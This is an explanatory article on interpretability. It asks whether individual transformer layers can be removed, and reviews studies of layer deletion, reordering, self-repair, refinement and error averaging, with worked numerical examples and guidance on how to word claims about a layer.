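In each network, either A or B can be removed, but not both. Once B is removed, removing A raises the loss by 1.3 instead of less than 0.01, although A hasn't changed. Whether a layer can be removed therefore depends on the rest of the network.

Removing layers distinguishes the two networks by their logit leads but hardly by their losses, because a larger lead barely lowers the loss once the answer is nearly certain. If each layer makes its own contribution, removing either one lowers the lead by 6 points and removing both lowers it by 12. If B only adds what is missing, removing either layer alone leaves the lead unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 6. A test for backup layers should therefore compare logits as well as losses. It also has to remove A, because B's update is exactly zero while A is in place, which makes B look idle.

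### Five readings of the same result

A layer that passes a removal test may be idle, but there are at least four other explanations:

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The layer is idle | Its update stays negligible even when other layers are missing | Removing it does harm once another layer has gone |
| It averages out error alongside similar layers | Damage starts small and grows faster as more of the group goes, whichever layers go first | One layer accounts for most of the group's effect |
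| It refines a nearly finished prediction | Removal changes the current token's probabilities but hardly affects later layers or later tokens | Later layers build on its update |
| It is a backup | It writes more of what is missing after the removal of an earlier layer | Its update stays the same |
| It serves inputs that the test left out | Removal does great damage to a few tokens or on another task | Removal does little damage on any token of a broad sample |

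These readings can overlap. A layer might refine predictions on most text and act as a backup on some of it.

### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

Early deletion experiments showed that models could tolerate losing a layer, but did not explain why. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other single layer barely raised perplexity. Experiments in 2016 had found similar robustness in image networks with skip connections, but not in those without them.

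Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. Interfering with the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Elsewhere, Lad and colleagues report that the models retained 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy. They measure accuracy by agreement with the intact model's top prediction, so at 72% more than a quarter of the predictions had changed, which would be unlikely if the layers were idle.

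Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the model's operations commute, meaning their order doesn't matter. But even layers that depend strongly on each other could produce this result. Let $u_A$ be A's update and $\delta_{AB}$ the change that A causes in B's update, which Kim and Lim measured. Swapping A and B moves the stream by $\delta_{AB} - \delta_{BA}$, while deleting A moves it by $u_A + \delta_{AB}$. Suppose both layers' updates have length 1 and each layer changes the other's update by half that length. If $u_A$, $\delta_{AB}$ and $\delta_{BA}$ are all perpendicular, the swap moves the stream by 0.71 and the deletion by 1.12.

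Lad and colleagues combine these experiments with other measurements into a hypothesis of four stages:

1. In *detokenization*, the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. In *feature engineering*, the model builds up features of the text but makes little progress towards the next token.
3. In *prediction ensembling*, which begins about halfway, many components jointly turn these features into candidates for the next token.
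4. In *residual sharpening*, the last layers remove features and candidates that would add noise.

Part of the evidence for the last two stages comes from the output weights of individual neurons. Neurons that raise the logits of particular tokens are most common about 85% of the way through the models, but neurons that lower the logits of particular tokens outnumber them in the final layers.

Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative and the boundaries between stages fuzzy, and they warn that averaging over many tokens may hide effects on particular kinds of token. They infer the prediction ensembling stage partly from the layers' robustness to deletion, so using that stage to explain why a layer can be removed would be circular. As separate evidence, they report that classifiers predicting whether the next word ends in "-ing" did better with several neurons than with one. However,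 additional inputs often help a classifier, whether or not the neurons work as an ensemble.

Later work supports a change near the middle more than it supports the exact stages. Csordás and colleagues found a sharp transition there in Llama 3.1 70B. They also question whether the falling share of attention to the previous five tokens is a sign of detokenization, since later heads might simply be attending to more of the text.

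#### Changing many middle layers at once

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) altered runs of middle layers in Llama2-7B and BERT-Large. They skipped the run, reversed it, shuffled it, or replaced every layer in it with a copy of the model's centre layer. They also ran the layers in parallel, giving them all the same input and averaging their outputs.

Copying the centre layer did by far the most damage, even more than skipping the whole run of layers. Shuffling the layers, reversing them and running them in parallel all did less damage than skipping them, so the layers still contributed something useful when they received inputs from the wrong layers. Sun, Pickett and colleagues conclude that the middle layers show "uniformity (but not redundancy)".

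The copying result rules out identical layers, but layers that share a task could still produce that result. Suppose ten layers are meant to jointly write a vector of length 10, and each writes a tenth of it plus an error of length 2 in a random direction. The errors of ten different layers add up to a length of about $2\sqrt{10} \approx 6.3$. Ten copies of one layer repeat the same error, which adds up to 20. Skipping all ten layers leaves an error of 10, so copying one layer ten times does more damage than skipping them all.

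The parallel experiment is hard to interpret because averaging the outputs of $M$ layers adds only $1/M$ of the sum of their updates to the stream. Sun, Pickett and colleagues found that feeding the result through the same layers several more times helped, and that the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to $M$. They had expected repetition to help if some layers contribute only after receiving the output of others. But the best number of passes would also grow in proportion to $M$ if repetition merely made up for the shrinking of the update by averaging.

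Changing the order of the layers reduced performance most on mathematics and reasoning tasks. When its middle layers ran in parallel, Llama2-7B set up a shopping problem correctly but then calculated that 16.50 × 3 = 50.50. Reordering also reduced performance more in Pythia-6.9B than in Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

### Refining a nearly finished prediction

Csordás and colleagues tested more directly what late layers contribute. In Llama 3.1 70B, relative updates drop near the middle, especially in the attention sublayers. To see whether later layers use what a given layer writes, they skipped that layer and measured how much each later layer's update changed, relative to the update's length. They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts so that rarely used connections would still count. Even so, layers in the second half had little influence on the layers after them, although they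 mattered for the current token's prediction.

In another version, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effect on later tokens. Apart from a few layers at the very top, layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those tokens. They also used the logit lens, a method for reading a prediction from the residual stream after each layer. These predictions began to approach the final one at about the same depth as the other changes.

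Together, these results favour refinement, the view that late layers adjust the prediction for the current token, mostly using information already in the stream. Each result would be weaker evidence alone. A short missing update changes the input to later layers very little, so those layers might respond weakly even if they used it. The stream after a late layer already contains most of the final sum, so its prediction should be close to the final one in any case, although this doesn't explain why predictions start to approach the final one in the middle layers.

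The pattern isn't universal. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to work independently of one another, and the model began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40. From there on, all the earlier computations seemed to matter.

#### Whether harder problems use later layers

If late layers carried out the last steps of a long calculation, one would expect harder problems to rely on them more. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score,

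$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later tokens. If three layers have effects of 6, 3 and 1, the score is 1.5. They used 20 examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, and for each number of reasoning steps in MQuAKE, whose questions require chaining several facts. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of steps.

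The score is a weighted average, so it can miss some changes. For example, effects of 1, 1, 1 and 1 in four layers give a score of 2.5, and so do effects of 2, 0, 0 and 2. The score also excludes effects on the current token, where the late layers matter most. Another measure did differ with the number of steps in a problem. In most Pythia models, updates pointed less along the residual stream on problems with more steps.

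Another experiment by Csordás and colleagues supports the depth score result. They replaced one token's stream with an uninformative average, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer's probabilities changed. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and tokens from later steps didn't stay important any deeper into the model than the rest. The architecture alone can't explain this, because small transformers they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps.

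Removing late layers can still be unsafe on hard problems. If every problem uses the same layers, hard problems use the late ones too, and a model can lose much of its accuracy on written mathematics when a single late layer is removed.

### Averaging out error

Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the streams of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers. The researchers tested only this pair of models.

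Spreading a computation across layers can still be useful if it averages out error. Suppose ten layers together have to raise a score by 1, and each adds 0.1 plus an independent error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected squared error is $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$. Without one layer, the total falls short by 0.1 on average and nine errors remain, so the expected squared error is $0.01 + 0.09$, which is still 0.1. Any single layer can therefore be removed without increasing the expected squared error, even though all ten contribute equally on average. Removing five layers increases it to $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3$, and removing all ten increases it to 1.

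Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that, in a language model with $\ell$ layers, most layers each contribute an error proportional to $1/\ell$. If these errors are independent, their total is proportional to $\sqrt\ell \cdot 1/\ell = 1/\sqrt\ell$. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth should fall as $1/\ell$.

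Liu and colleagues compare this with two other ways a model might use depth. Its layers might follow a smooth path in small steps, like a numerical integration. Once training has converged, a model with $\ell$ layers would then have an error per step proportional to $1/\ell^2$. If these errors are independent, the total error scales as $\ell^{-3/2}$ and the loss falls as $1/\ell^3$. Alternatively, the layers might build increasingly abstract features, and simple tokens should then stop changing early. In Pythia-410M only about 0.4% of tokens did, and those the researchers inspected were the first tokens of documents, which are often unusual for other reasons.

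Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle by which a middle layer turns the stream was roughly proportional to $1/\ell$, and neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated. In a formula fitted to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla family of models, the loss falls as $\ell^{-1.2}$, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the exponent. This exponent is much closer to the one expected from averaging than to the one expected from a converged smooth path.

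Weak correlation between neighbouring updates isn't enough to tell whether layers share a task. If 30 updates each have length 1 and every pair has a cosine of 0.1, their common part adds up to a length of $30\sqrt{0.1} \approx 9.5$, while the rest adds up to only $\sqrt{30 \times 0.9} \approx 5.2$. Weakly correlated updates can therefore make a large common contribution. But if the cosines are exactly zero, the updates have no common part, and each layer may be writing something different. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing all pairs of updates and measuring the damage from removing different subsets of layers.

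The exponent isn't decisive either. Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks to imitate deeper ones. When the deeper network followed a smooth path, the exponent was also near 1 early in training and rose towards 3 only later. It rose more slowly when the target distributions were sharply peaked, as they often are for the next token in ordinary text. Whether the exponent rules out a smooth path in language models therefore depends on how fully those models have converged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other mechanisms with the same signature.

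#### Two groups of layers for one fact

Liu and colleagues propose that layers form groups with different functions and that averaging happens within each group, so averaging doesn't require all layers to do the same thing. They illustrate this with Pythia-12B and the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

Liu and colleagues first corrupted the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which made the model fail to predict "Seattle". They then restored one token's residual stream at one layer to its uncorrupted value and measured the probability of "Seattle". Restoring it raised that probability in two separate groups of layers. According to them, the earlier group retrieves information about the Space Needle, and the later one extracts "Seattle" from it in response to the word "downtown" in the prompt. Within each group, the recovered probability fluctuated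 from layer to layer, which suggests that no single layer holds the fact.

If this is right, a layer can be removable even though its group is indispensable. But the experiment used only one prompt in one model. Restoring a stream also restores everything that earlier layers have written to it, so the experiment shows where the information is available but not which layer produced it.

### Later layers that make up for a loss

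Removing a layer that does important work can leave the model's output almost unchanged, because later layers compensate for its absence. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed this by comparing a layer's direct and total effects on a token's logit. The direct effect is the change in the logit when the layer's output changes but the outputs of all later layers stay fixed. The total effect is the change when later layers can respond.

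McGrath and colleagues tested a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing a layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though disrupting later layers could have made it larger. In the examples they give, a later attention layer raised the logit of the model's preferred token more than before, and late MLPs that had been lowering this logit lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a removal test on a layer that directly contributes 1 to the logit would show a loss of only about 0.3.

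The same drop in a logit after a layer is removed can mean two different things. Suppose the layer adds 1 to the logit and a later MLP subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the layer also removes that response, so the logit falls by 0.3, which is what the two contributed together in the intact model. Now suppose instead that a later layer adds 0.7 only when the first one is missing. The logit again falls by 0.3, but in the intact model the first layer raised it by the full 1. Recording the later layers' updates with and without the removal distinguishes these cases.

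McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, so models can develop this behaviour without being trained with parts missing. The results are also compatible with the weak influence that Csordás and colleagues found between late layers, because a small change in a later update could restore most of the lost logit. For example, if an update has length 10, raising its component along the right token's direction from 0 to 1 changes the update by only 10%.

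#### Self-repair in single heads

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair in individual attention heads on ordinary training text. They define it as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

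Self-repair has been found in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Because of this variation, a layer's contribution can't be calculated by applying a fixed correction factor to the result of a removal test.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, the logit changes by

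$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect and no later layer responds. With a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

This rescaling does much less to restore the model's preference for the correct token, because it enlarges competing logits too. Suppose a rival token has a logit of 9, to which the head contributed nothing. Removing the head shrinks the correct token's lead from 1 to 0.51, compared with 0.50 without the rescaling. The rescaling therefore restores 0.19 of the correct token's logit but only 0.01 of its lead. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough. A test based on differences between logits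 would largely avoid the problem.

Removing a layer sets its output to zero, which can change the length of the residual stream especially strongly. Rushing and Nanda recommend replacing the output with the layer's output on other text, or holding the normalisation fixed. That is good advice for studying a layer's role, but a test of whether a shortened model works should still use zero, since the shortened model will run that way.

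Two runs of the model can separate a whole layer's direct effect from the response of later layers. The first run removes the layer's update and holds all later updates at their original values, so the final stream changes by exactly the missing update. The second also removes the layer's update but lets the later layers recompute theirs. If the prediction changes a lot in the first run but hardly at all in the second, the later layers have compensated, and the removal test has understated what the layer contributes.

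One explanation for self-repair is that each layer reduces whatever error remains in the prediction held in the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda find some support for this in heads that copy a name from earlier in the text. On one task, some of these heads copied the name only after earlier heads were removed, so they seemed to be mere backups. On other text, they also copied names in the intact model. The explanation doesn't account for why heads that continue repeated sequences don't seem to be repaired, although Rushing and Nanda describe this evidence as anecdotal.

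### Inputs that the test leaves out

The name-copying heads show that a component can seem to be only a backup on one task but be used regularly on another. Such use is easy to miss when the loss is averaged over many tokens. If removing a layer adds 5 to the loss on one token in 1,000, the average loss rises by only 0.005 and perplexity by about 0.5%.

The choice of benchmark can have the same effect. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) looks for the layers that matter most when adding knowledge to a model. It deletes layers from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, measures the drop on two multiple-choice benchmarks, and identifies the early layers as the most important. It uses these benchmarks because deleting or inserting layers had reduced accuracy on written mathematics and programming to zero. Its ranking therefore applies to choosing an answer and may not apply to writing one.

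Sentence structure can matter too. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension of LLM representations*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the intrinsic dimension of the stream for simple and complex sentences in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which the stream varies over a set of sentences.

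Nesting clauses with "that" instead of joining them with "and" raised the intrinsic dimension from about the middle of most models onwards. Sentences such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" also had a higher dimension than simpler versions, but mainly in the earlier layers. A test on only one of these kinds of sentence could therefore miss the layers that respond most to the other. A higher dimension alone doesn't show that the model uses the extra variation, but Baroni and colleagues report that removing layers confirms the trends.

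### Which wording the evidence supports

The wording of a claim about a layer should match the evidence for it:

| Evidence | Supported wording | Unsupported wording |
|---|---|---|
| A small relative update | "The layer changes the stream little on this text." | "The layer does nothing." |
| A small Jacobian of the update | "The update responds weakly to small changes in the stream." | "The layer is an identity map." |
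| A useful bound on the effect of removal | "Removal changes the final stream by at most this much on inputs that meet the conditions." | "The layer has no role." |
| Nearly unchanged predictions after removing one layer | "The model can do without this layer on this task if all other layers stay." | "The layer is redundant." |
| Good scores after recovery training | "A shorter model can relearn the task." | "The original model didn't use the layer." |
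| An effect on the current token but hardly any on later layers or tokens | "The layer refines the current prediction." | "The layer isn't needed for reasoning." |
| A later layer that writes more of what is missing | "The later layer partly compensates for the removal." | "The two layers have the same role." |

Whether an explanation can leave out a layer depends on what it is meant to explain. If a layer only makes the model more confident, an account of which answer the model chooses can omit it, but an account of the model's probabilities can't.

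1. State the behaviour, the inputs and the acceptable error in advance.
2. Remove all the omitted layers at once.
3. Compare the predictions token by token, and look at the largest changes as well as the average.
4. Check that the remaining layers still write what they wrote in the intact model. If they have compensated, the shortened model may reach the same answer in a different way, and the explanation would describe the wrong computation.
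5. If a layer adds the same vector on every input, keep that vector in the explanation as a constant. It may matter for the prediction even though it carries no information about the input.

In the example where B adds to the score only when it falls short, A supplies the answer in the intact model, so an explanation of that model can omit B. Predicting what happens when A is missing would require including B. If both layers write, an explanation without B can describe A as sufficient for choosing the right answer, but not as necessary, and it will predict a lead of 5 instead of the model's 11.
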